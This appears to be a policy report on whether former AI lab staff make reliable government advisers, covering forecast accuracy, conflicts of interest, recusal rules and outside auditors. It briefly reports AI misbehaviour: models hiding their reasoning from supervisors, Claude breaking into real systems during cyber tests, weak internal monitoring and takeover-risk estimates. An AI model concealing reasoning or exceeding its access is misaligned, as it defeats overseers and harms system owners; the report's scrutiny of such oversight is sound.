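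The forecasts available from current lab staff come mostly from company leaders. Todd found that leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly. What they predicted would happen within six months generally took six to 18 months. Their forecasts were still more accurate than those of the experts or superforecasters, although leaders also have some power to make their forecasts come true. Leaders also disagree with each other. The *scorecard* lists Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as expecting AGI by the end of 2026, which looks too early, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as giving about even odds of AGI by 2030.

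Nobody seems to have published forecasts from a panel of ordinary lab employees, and the closest substitute is second-hand testimony. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told the same Senate hearing as Saunders that many people inside the companies thought they might reach human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could be one to three years away. Saunders told senators that many people inside OpenAI talked about odds similar to his. If both were right, his 10% estimate was fairly ordinary at OpenAI.

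### Did working in a lab help?

The three former employees predicted the pace of AI progress better than the superforecasters and the surveyed researchers did, but not clearly better than bullish outsiders. *AI 2027* was close on 2025 revenue, while the 421 forecasters were off by nearly half, though the scenario came out a few months later, when newer figures were available. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified, the scenario by about ten points and the forecasters by seven. The gap between the 421 forecasters and the LEAP panel on FrontierMath looks wider than the gap between the scenario and the forecasters on either measure, even allowing for slight differences in how the two surveys measured the score. Watching the trend closely seems to have mattered more than having worked at OpenAI.

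*AI 2027* allows a comparison between two co-authors with the same data, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who became known through forecasting tournaments. In early 2026, Lifland's median date for full coding automation was in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029. Events since then have fit Kokotajlo's forecast better. But he was already forecasting fast progress before he joined OpenAI, so his job there may not explain the difference.

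The former employees all erred by overestimating the leading labs. Aschenbrenner expected the labs' secrets to stop open models from catching up, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected one company to lead by three to nine months, and Saunders credited OpenAI's model with a medal it hadn't won. All three left OpenAI between February and April 2024, when its model had been the most celebrated in the world for a year. They may have come away with an exaggerated idea of its lead. Three errors could be a coincidence, but an official might reasonably discount a former employee's claims about their old lab's strength.

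Accuracy did not fall steadily with time since leaving a lab. The clearest factual error came seven months after departure, while the most detailed forecast, made at twelve months, was fairly accurate. Kokotajlo's forecasts from the end of his second year out now look too slow. Fading knowledge could explain this, but the forecasts were also a sensible response to 2025, when progress on most measures lagged behind his scenario.

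There is better evidence of what he no longer had access to. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but it called its uncertainty "extremely wide". People on OpenAI's training team would have known whether their own company had done one.

### Claims about conduct

Former employees should add most on what happened inside OpenAI, which forecasting panels can't report. Saunders testified that for long periods, security holes would have let him and hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought. The two accounts agree but aren't fully independent, because both men had worked on OpenAI's superalignment effort. No public record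 appears to settle the matter, though OpenAI's access logs from 2023 might.

Other claims have held up better. Saunders described the same exit terms that Kokotajlo had refused to sign. OpenAI had abandoned those terms in May 2024, after the press revealed them. Saunders also said that managers picked release dates first and fitted the safety work into the time left. David Robinson made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2026. His complaint is some evidence that Saunders's account stayed true for two years, far longer than any claim Saunders could have made about a particular model.

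Many disputes about a company's conduct are about degree, so both sides can be telling the truth. Senator Josh Hawley read out earlier testimony by Sam Altman that OpenAI tested extensively and brought in outside experts before each release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company that way, but she thought the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether the safety team joined at the start or a couple of weeks before the deadline. An official can judge such a dispute only after asking for specifics, such as when the company chose a launch date and when testing began.

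### Warnings that nobody can score yet

A single warning such as Saunders's 10% is hard to test. Suppose a sceptic had put the same risk at 1%. If September 2027 passes without a catastrophe, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 99% chance and Saunders 90%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. It would take more than 30 independent warnings of this kind, none followed by a catastrophe, to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour Saunders by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

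Some smaller predictions can already be checked. Saunders warned in 2024 that future systems might hide misbehaviour from the people supervising them. By November 2026 staff were telling reporters that some unreleased models did hide their reasoning. *AI 2027* may have been wrong in predicting that 2025 would bring no public incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless a user had deliberately provoked it. Its authors now list a possible counterexample, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". These results help in judging whether the people giving the warnings understand the problem, but they don't show that AI will escape human control.

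Progress in these years was faster than most people expected, so anyone who had forecast fast progress looks wise, whatever they based it on. This makes all three men's records look better than they otherwise would. Fame adds to the effect, because few people check forgotten forecasts. All three also left the same company within about two months of each other. A fair test would need former employees of several labs, including some who expected AI to stall.

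A fuller check would also need the advice that governments receive. Aschenbrenner, Saunders and Kokotajlo were speaking in public, where a striking claim gets more attention than a careful one. Someone like Leung or Irving, briefing a minister in private with recent test results, may or may not be much more accurate, and outsiders can't tell. A ministry could find out by recording each adviser's forecasts with a date and a probability, and scoring them a year later.

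## Conflicts of interest and political trust

An adviser who makes accurate forecasts may still have a conflict of interest, such as owning shares in a company that the government tests. That conflict may affect only which tests an official runs first or how they word a finding.

### What people bring besides knowledge

Shares are the easiest interest to measure. Suppose a former employee joins a testing office with $3 million of vested shares in their old lab. If a critical government report cut the lab's value by 2%, they would lose $60,000, roughly a third of a year's pay at UK AISI's salary cap. That could lead even an honest person to read a borderline result a little generously. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested, defended his credibility by citing his lack of financial interest, telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

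Officials who sell their shares in a former employer may still have friends there. Those friends help them keep up with the news, but the friendships also make it harder to publish a report that embarrasses the friends. Officials who left after a fight may instead look for faults in the company. Some will feel both loyalty and resentment, because they like the safety team and are angry with the executives who overruled it. Confidentiality agreements add a legal duty to the former employer.

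The hope of a later job at a lab also affects officials who have never worked at one. Most UK AISI researchers could presumably get an offer from a lab, and so could a career civil servant who has learned to test frontier models. Hiring only career officials would therefore not remove this conflict of interest.

### The rules in Washington and London

Both countries rely on disclosure, the sale of shares and recusal (staying out of matters in which one has an interest). The American rules are more detailed.

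| Interest | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Senior officials publish their holdings and many others report them privately. Working on a matter that affects one's own finances is a crime without a waiver or exemption. | Officials declare shares whose value their job could affect and stay out of decisions that could affect it. |
| Former employer | For a year, officials normally stay out of cases and contracts involving the employer unless their agency lets them take part. | No general fixed period; the department decides case by case. |
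| Talks about a new job | Officials stay out of matters affecting a company while they discuss a job with it. | Staff report approaches that could create a conflict. |
| After government | A permanent ban on representing others to the government in a specific case they worked on, and a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency for senior staff. | Some new jobs need permission for up to two years, and the government can impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban. |

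Shares in private AI labs are harder to deal with than most shares under American conflict-of-interest rules. An official can hold up to $15,000 of a publicly traded company's shares and still work on a case involving it, but the exemption doesn't cover private companies. Even a small stake in a private lab could therefore disqualify an official from testing its models. Selling may also take months, because staff at private companies can usually sell only when the company arranges it. The government can let officials defer the tax on a sale that it requires.

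A lab could also try to help a departing researcher by letting them keep unvested shares. If it makes that exception because the researcher is going into government, and the shares are worth more than $10,000, American rules bar the researcher from government matters involving the lab for two years.

President Biden's political appointees also promised to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The order would not have covered Christiano's post, because it was not political.

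Britain leaves more to judgement. Ian Hogarth had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic, when the government chose him to chair its taskforce in 2023, and he agreed to measures to manage the conflict. The government does not appear to have published what Leung or Irving agreed to do about their former employers, so outsiders can't tell whether Leung took part in her institute's tests of OpenAI's models.

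### What recusal costs

A one-year recusal starts when a person's knowledge is freshest. If knowledge has a half-life of *H* months, and an official has to stay out of matters involving the old employer for *T* months after leaving it, the share of its total usefulness that the government loses is

1 − 2^(−T/H)

Usefulness here means the amount of knowledge left, added up over every month in which the official could have applied it. If knowledge of training methods is useful only while it is both true and secret, with the four-month half-life assumed earlier, a one-year recusal wastes about 88% of its usefulness and a two-year recusal wastes 98%. If the knowledge only has to be true, the figures are 50% and 75%. For knowledge of how a company makes decisions, a one-year recusal wastes 37%, assuming that knowledge stays true with an 18-month half-life.

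Someone on garden leave is still an employee, so the one-year US cooling-off period presumably begins only when the leave ends. A senior DeepMind researcher who spent 12 months on garden leave in London and then joined CAISI might not be allowed to test Google's models until two years after last working with them.

These figures overstate the loss to the government as a whole, because recusal applies to particular cases and contracts. From the first day, a former Anthropic researcher could write general guidance on testing or test OpenAI's models, but could not run the test of the next Claude. The agency can also authorise an exception, based partly on how hard it would be to give the work to somebody else, which may often be very hard at an office as small as CAISI.

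Christiano's recusal goes much further. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, announced that he was joining its board while serving as a senior technical adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote, he will stay out of all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. But the government hired him to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024).

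The ban on testing any company's models seems reasonable given the law. American officials must treat the financial interests of an organisation on whose board they sit as their own, and the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. A bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI, so Christiano may have an interest in every evaluation of a leading model.

His appointment also makes his knowledge of OpenAI much more current, because he now sits on the committee that oversees safety across the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, the latter as a non-voting observer. He probably knows more about OpenAI's safety work now than at any time since 2021, but the government's testers can't ask him about it.

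It is less clear how much government work he still does. fnnews (2026), a South Korean financial news site, reported that he had left CAISI but remained an adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The Foundation's version is probably more reliable, because the Foundation had to state his position accurately to explain the recusal.

### Collin Burns's few days at CAISI

According to his LinkedIn profile, Burns worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, as a member of technical staff at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI. His knowledge was about as current as a former employee's can be, and he had probably been on Anthropic's staff while Mythos Preview was still secret. Even Irving had been out of a lab for four months when he joined government.

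The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, summarised the Post as reporting that officials removed him once they realised he had worked at Anthropic. If so, they had missed something on his public profile, and Commerce had chosen the head of a politically sensitive office without making sure the White House agreed.

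*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a gentler version. Mitchell's sources said Commerce had picked Burns but selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and gave no reason for the change.

The two versions mainly disagree about whether Burns had started and who made the decision. According to a note on Mitchell's story, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests he had already started. In November the Associated Press also reported that the director was hired and then fired within days. The Post's account therefore seems closer to what happened, though "onboarding" could also describe the first four days of a government job. No published account seems to accuse Burns of wrongdoing.

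His former employer was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court.

Yet parts of the same government wanted Anthropic's technology. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos Preview. On 29 April, less than a week after Mitchell's story, Axios reported that the White House was developing guidance that would let agencies bypass the supply-chain label and use Anthropic's newest models. The Pentagon hadn't softened, and that week Hegseth told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

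The White House removed a man who had inside knowledge of Mythos just as it was working out how to use Mythos. Fall had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, and before that ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. He knew government research well, but nothing in his published career suggests he had worked at a frontier lab, and he resigned after three months.

The ordinary rules could have dealt with Burns's conflict by keeping him out of matters involving Anthropic until about April 2027, unless Commerce made an exception. That summer, while the recusal would still have applied, Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities and lifted them after about two weeks, as the Daily Signal reported in July. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong. Burns would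 probably have been the best-informed person at Commerce on that subject, but a strict recusal would have kept him out of the discussions.

He might still have been worth hiring, because he could have advised on every other company and on how to build tests in general. His removal also narrowed the range of views the government hears, because he was apparently the first to go straight from Anthropic to a senior government post. Other Anthropic staff may hesitate to follow him, since they would give up their unvested shares for a job that could end within a week.

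### The objections to Christiano

Two years earlier, some people had opposed Christiano's appointment because of his beliefs. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if he got a senior post at the new AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism gives great weight to humanity's distant future. Critics think both lead people to neglect harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, in favour of speculative catastrophes.

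The article relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. One complained that the hiring process had been rushed and kept quiet. Nobody in the article objected to his years at OpenAI, perhaps because he had left three years earlier.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work that Biden's executive order had given the institute, such as assessing whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. But Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. NIST was used to careful measurement, and the new institute would have to measure hypothetical risks. He thought the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, should reconsider an appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists.

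Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano anyway on 16 April 2024, along with four other executives, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The press was still calling him an "AI doomer" that month, as in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. No wave of public resignations seems to have followed, and he stayed in government under Trump, though Trump's officials had little sympathy for his views on risk. His job may have helped him stay, because he was to test models for "capabilities of national security concern", which is close to what the Trump administration later told the office to concentrate on.

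Christiano's views on AI risk have not softened. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of AI causing a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. The three-year figure is higher than the 10% that Saunders gave the Senate. Two months later, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slows down.

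The 2024 critics could fairly say they had understood him correctly. But by 2026 these fears were less unusual among people in the industry, as the lab employees' petition that July showed. An official can sell shares or stay out of a case, but can't set aside a belief in the same way. A government can still make sure that people with other beliefs check the work, and that the tests measure something a sceptic would accept.

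He also seems to have expected questions about his new role. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every lab by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### From government to the labs

Christiano's move was one of several in 2026. In June OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former senior White House adviser and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He joined in July to lead Strategic Futures, a policy team that studies the risks of frontier AI and how labs, governments and society fit together (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Earlier, in June 2024, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board (OpenAI, 2024).

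The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in government, counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials at AI companies by August 2026 (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). Its definition of an AI company includes chip makers, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI, so the number who joined frontier labs must be smaller.

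The 100 people the project counted would equal about 2.5% of the roughly 4,000 political posts a president fills, though some of those people were career staff. Without a similar count for banking or drug companies, nobody can say whether that is a lot. The project found people through targeted searches, so the true number could be higher.

Moves from government to AI companies show former lab employees now in government what they might do next. An official who expects a job offer from OpenAI in two years has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company today, and US law does not require recusal until the official starts looking for that job. An official's government contacts, like a lobbyist's, lose value as colleagues leave, so anyone hoping to profit from them also has a reason not to wait too long.

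### Are officials from industry softer?

AI testing offices are too young for a study of their own staff, but researchers have looked at other agencies. William Gormley (1979) studied votes at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, and found that commissioners who had worked in the industry sided with it more often, though party affiliation mattered more. Jeffrey Cohen (1986) followed the commission over a longer period and found only a mild effect of past employment. He also found that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to the industry in their last year.

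Financial ties seem to matter most when they are to one company. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined votes by nearly 1,400 outside advisers on American drug approvals between 1997 and 2011. Compared with advisers who had no ties, those with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor, which would raise an even chance to 60%. Those who had sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds, which would raise it to 83%. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

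Those people were temporary advisers, so they are a good comparison for a part-time AI adviser but a poorer one for a full-time official who has sold all their holdings. The results suggest that a former employee who has worked at three labs is safer than one who still has shares in one lab.

The clearest evidence of favours to future employers comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted 10–20% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially when those firms were recruiting. The extra patents attracted fewer citations, so the examiners probably weren't just recognising good work from companies they admired.

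Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, mostly behaved differently. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) tracked the careers of 336 of its lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who left for firms that defended clients against the commission had generally enforced the law more aggressively than those who stayed, which fits the idea that a tough record impresses future employers. Lawyers based in Washington were an exception, with some evidence of leniency.

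An ambitious tester at UK AISI could have reason to be either tough on labs or lenient. Finding a serious flaw in a model demonstrates skill, and labs hire people who find flaws. An official who negotiates access or drafts rules has fewer chances to demonstrate skill and more reason to be agreeable. If that is right, the rules on later jobs should be stricter for policy staff than for testers.

There is less research on whether past experience makes officials better at their work. The closest evidence comes from Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), which examined reviewers of about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were biased in favour of applicants working in their own area, but they were also better at telling good projects from bad ones. Overall, their expertise helped funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed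 them, so excluding these reviewers could have made decisions worse. Grant reviewers are not regulators, and bias in a safety test could do more harm than wasting grant money, because it could let a dangerous model through. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that the least conflicted person is always the best choice.

All of these studies needed hundreds or thousands of similar decisions. To detect a bias that raised officials' rate of favourable findings from 50% to 60%, a researcher would need nearly 400 decisions from conflicted officials and as many from others. CAISI's 40 or so evaluations are far too few to reveal such a bias. Instead of looking back at its own results, a testing office could publish each recusal and have someone with no tie to the company repeat a few of the tests.

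## Former staff compared with current staff and other sources

A government that can't recruit enough former lab staff, or doesn't trust them, can use other sources. Current employees can brief officials with their employer's permission. Independent researchers read what the labs publish and hear some of the gossip. Government testers use the models themselves, and outside auditors have started working inside the companies. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of the models they use internally.

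The table gives a rough judgement of each source. Cost means the cost to the government.

| Source | Freshness | Frankness | Companies covered | Can others check it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | Fixed at departure, unless they regain access | High on conduct, low on trade secrets | One to three, seen at different dates | Rarely, without documents | A meeting or a salary |
| Current staff | Days old | Limited by permission and shares | One | Rarely | Almost nothing |
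| Independent researchers | Weeks or months behind staff | High | All, but thinly | Usually, since they publish | A meeting or a grant |
| Government testers | Often weeks ahead of release | High within government | Several | Yes, by repeating the test | Millions a year |
| Outside auditors | Days old while they are inside | High on conclusions, lower on evidence | One to four so far | Partly, because companies redact | Low if donors or companies pay |
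| Required reports | Up to three months old | The company chooses the words | All large developers | Only with powers of inspection | Staff to read them |

The rows overlap because former lab employees appear in several of them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who founded an auditing group, both used to work at OpenAI. A government that consults auditors is often hearing from former lab employees who have regained access to the labs.

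### Current staff and leavers

An engineer at Anthropic uses models that the public hasn't seen, while one who left a year ago remembers much weaker ones. An official who wants to know what AI can do now should prefer the current engineer.

A current lab employee who briefs a minister has usually asked permission first, and their shares may gain or lose value depending on what the minister does. They can mislead without lying by leaving things out, and an official who has never worked at a lab may not notice.

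Employees speak more freely about their opinions than about events. OpenAI shared the *Pacing the Frontier* petition from its own account, as *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) noted, so employees there were hardly dissenting by signing it. Evan Hubinger could publish his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone and keep his job at Anthropic, but Anthropic would not let METR publish estimates of the company's algorithmic progress.

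A small calculation shows when a leaver's frankness makes up for the age of what they know. Suppose a current employee will tell an official a share *c* of what they know about a subject, and a former employee will tell a share *f*. Half of the leaver's knowledge stops being true every *h* months. If both once knew the same amount, then *t* months after leaving, the leaver still gives the official more true information as long as

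f × 2^(−t/h) > c

which means that *t* is less than h × log₂(f/c). The next table uses the half-lives guessed earlier for how long each kind of knowledge stays true.

| Subject | Half-life (h), months | Months a leaver stays ahead if 1.5 times as frank | If 3 times as frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and release dates | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| What unreleased models can do | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Training methods | 12 | 7 | 19 |
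| How the company decides | 18 | 11 | 29 |

The frankness gap probably differs between subjects. Training methods are trade secrets that leavers must protect as strictly as current staff do, so *f* and *c* may be almost equal there, and the official gains nothing by asking the leaver. The gap is likely to be widest on how managers behave, because current staff risk their jobs and unvested shares by discussing it. What leavers know about it also ages slowly. The formula treats everything a leaver volunteers as accurate when they left, which overstates the reliability of people who left angry.

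### What confidentiality allows

Confidentiality duties usually outlast the job, and American law makes only narrow exceptions. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence without trade-secret liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. British law overrides a confidentiality clause when a worker discloses certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Neither exception covers general advice on how labs test their models.

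California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, has slightly widened the American exception. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who tells an official that a published safety report is misleading may now be reporting a violation. It also bars retaliation against staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. Neither rule lets a former employee regularly brief a ministry on how the company trains its models.

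Former employees can lower their legal risk by keeping to public documents, general industry practice and the kinds of records a company keeps. If officials need more, a legislature can subpoena the person, and a private contract is not normally a defence.

A company could also lend a researcher to a government for a few months. The researcher would have current knowledge and could discuss whatever the company had cleared. But the company would choose the researcher, who would want to be on good terms with it after returning. The main US program for such loans, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, excludes for-profit companies.

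### What METR found with access

METR's October 2026 review is good evidence that access changes conclusions, because the only non-public material its reviewers saw was the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also wrote a public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight.

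Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its own use of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider would have struggled to guess this, because the public version has a long appendix on that monitoring, including a section on important limitations, and looks like a full account.

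A former employee who had worked on that monitoring until July could have told an official something similar, if willing to describe incidents the company had kept private, but reading the internal report was simpler and put nobody at legal risk.

METR's other reviews were also less reassuring than the reports they examined. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Brinsa notes that METR's November review drew on the private August report, where METR found figures that implied a speedup of 1.97 times on one leading indicator, while the public version had put the speedup below two. These are reviews by one organisation of one company, and people who choose to work at METR may be more worried than most, although the 1.97 figure came from Anthropic's own numbers.

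Deeper access has made it harder to publish the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it redacted nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. The November assessment was heavily redacted. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence redacted, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

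Redactions matter less to a government than to the public, because an official with the power to read the full report doesn't need it published. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, and he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

An outsider's request can also lead a company to find an incident it had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A former employee could hardly have warned officials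 about the January incident when the company itself had apparently overlooked it.

Looking at one company can mislead even a reviewer with good access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A current or former employee of one lab couldn't settle the question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a broader approach, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside their own companies.

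### Auditors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

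Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company thinks evaluators need, including expertise in how tests go wrong and independence from the company they evaluate, which rules out owning its shares. Many former Anthropic employees would not meet that standard until they sold their stock. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

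Dario Amodei compared METR's arrangement with Anthropic to bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) calls the comparison badly wrong because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside from an audit.

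The objection about authority seems right. The objection about independence looks weaker since METR's October and November reviews, which appeared after Gyges wrote and publicly criticised Anthropic's case. METR took no payment for the November work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Repeating this at six companies every quarter would take about 13 full-time people. The American testing centre had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025, so it couldn't do this without dropping much of its other work.

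Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone has agreed what the controls should be. A company that wanted an easy audit could take advantage of that.

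Auditors hired in this way would know current models and could ask for records, which former employees can't do. But they would depend on the company for access and perhaps for fees. Former staff could help officials judge an audit by pointing out which teams the auditors never interviewed.

### Reports and inspectors required by law

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Buck Shlegeris considers this a weak form of the transparency that would give outsiders some of what employees know.

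The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests, so a company may be more candid in them than in a published report. But the company decides what its own assessment covers, and the maximum fine for breaking the law is $1 million per violation, which is tiny relative to a leading lab's revenue. The summaries also go to a state emergency office, not directly to the federal or British testers who would understand them best, so an emergency planner might well want a former lab employee's help interpreting them.

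Voluntary reports can be surprisingly candid. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists admissions from the August document, including exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure, training on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The first is close to what Shlegeris had wanted to know about and could not learn from friends at the labs. An official could learn all this for free from one independent researcher's summary, but outsiders cannot tell from the document alone which admissions are missing.

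Some members of Congress want to put government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do this and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Unlike METR's evaluators, the government's could stay even if the company wanted them to leave.

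Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028, when AI's time horizons would have grown about 32-fold at METR's recent rate. The government would also need evaluators who know what to look for inside a lab. Former lab staff are the obvious recruits, but the rules on shares and former employers would keep many of them from evaluating the company they know best for at least a year.

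### Finding people in a crisis

A government would not have time to build a testing office during an emergency. In 2025, researchers interviewed current and former American officials and outside experts about where the government could find AI security specialists at short notice. They considered crises such as the theft of a powerful model or a hidden flaw in the AI that defends a power grid, and concluded that officials would have to draw on specialists from several sectors at once.

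| Sector | What it offers | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| AI and technology companies | Nearly every skill, and experience with the newest systems | Pay, shares, foreign citizenship, employers who need the staff |
| Federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and RAND | Staff with security clearances and existing contracts | Too few AI specialists |
| Universities | Deep theory, and fewer conflicts over shares | Little experience of emergencies, scattered talent |
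| Nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research | Specialised safety skills, lower pay expectations | Small numbers |
| Independent researchers | Rare expertise on narrow subjects | Unusual CVs that hiring rules filter out |

The research centres were the easiest to use quickly, but the interviewers judged that they couldn't supply enough people on their own. The companies had the most expertise but were the hardest to recruit from, and they might refuse to lend their best people in a crisis, when the companies themselves would need them most.

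Hiring takes three to six months even under the government's faster procedures, and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year. If an official started recruiting a lab employee on the day a crisis began, and the person resigned at once, the crisis might be over before they arrived. Assuming the four-month half-life used earlier, about a third to three-fifths of their special knowledge of training methods would still be both true and secret by then.

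Researchers have proposed a reserve corps of people whom the government would vet and train in advance and call up when needed. Former lab staff would suit it well because they have no employer to object, and those who have sold their shares avoid the worst conflicts of interest. Their preparation would have to include work with current models, though, because only about a quarter of what a reservist knew about how models are trained would still be true two years after leaving a lab.

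If thieves stole a company's model, the government would first need that company's current staff, since only they would know how the model worked and who had access to it. The company would want to help catch the thieves but might be less eager to explain how they got in. A former member of its security team could tell officials which weaknesses people had complained about before the theft.

### What can the newest model do?

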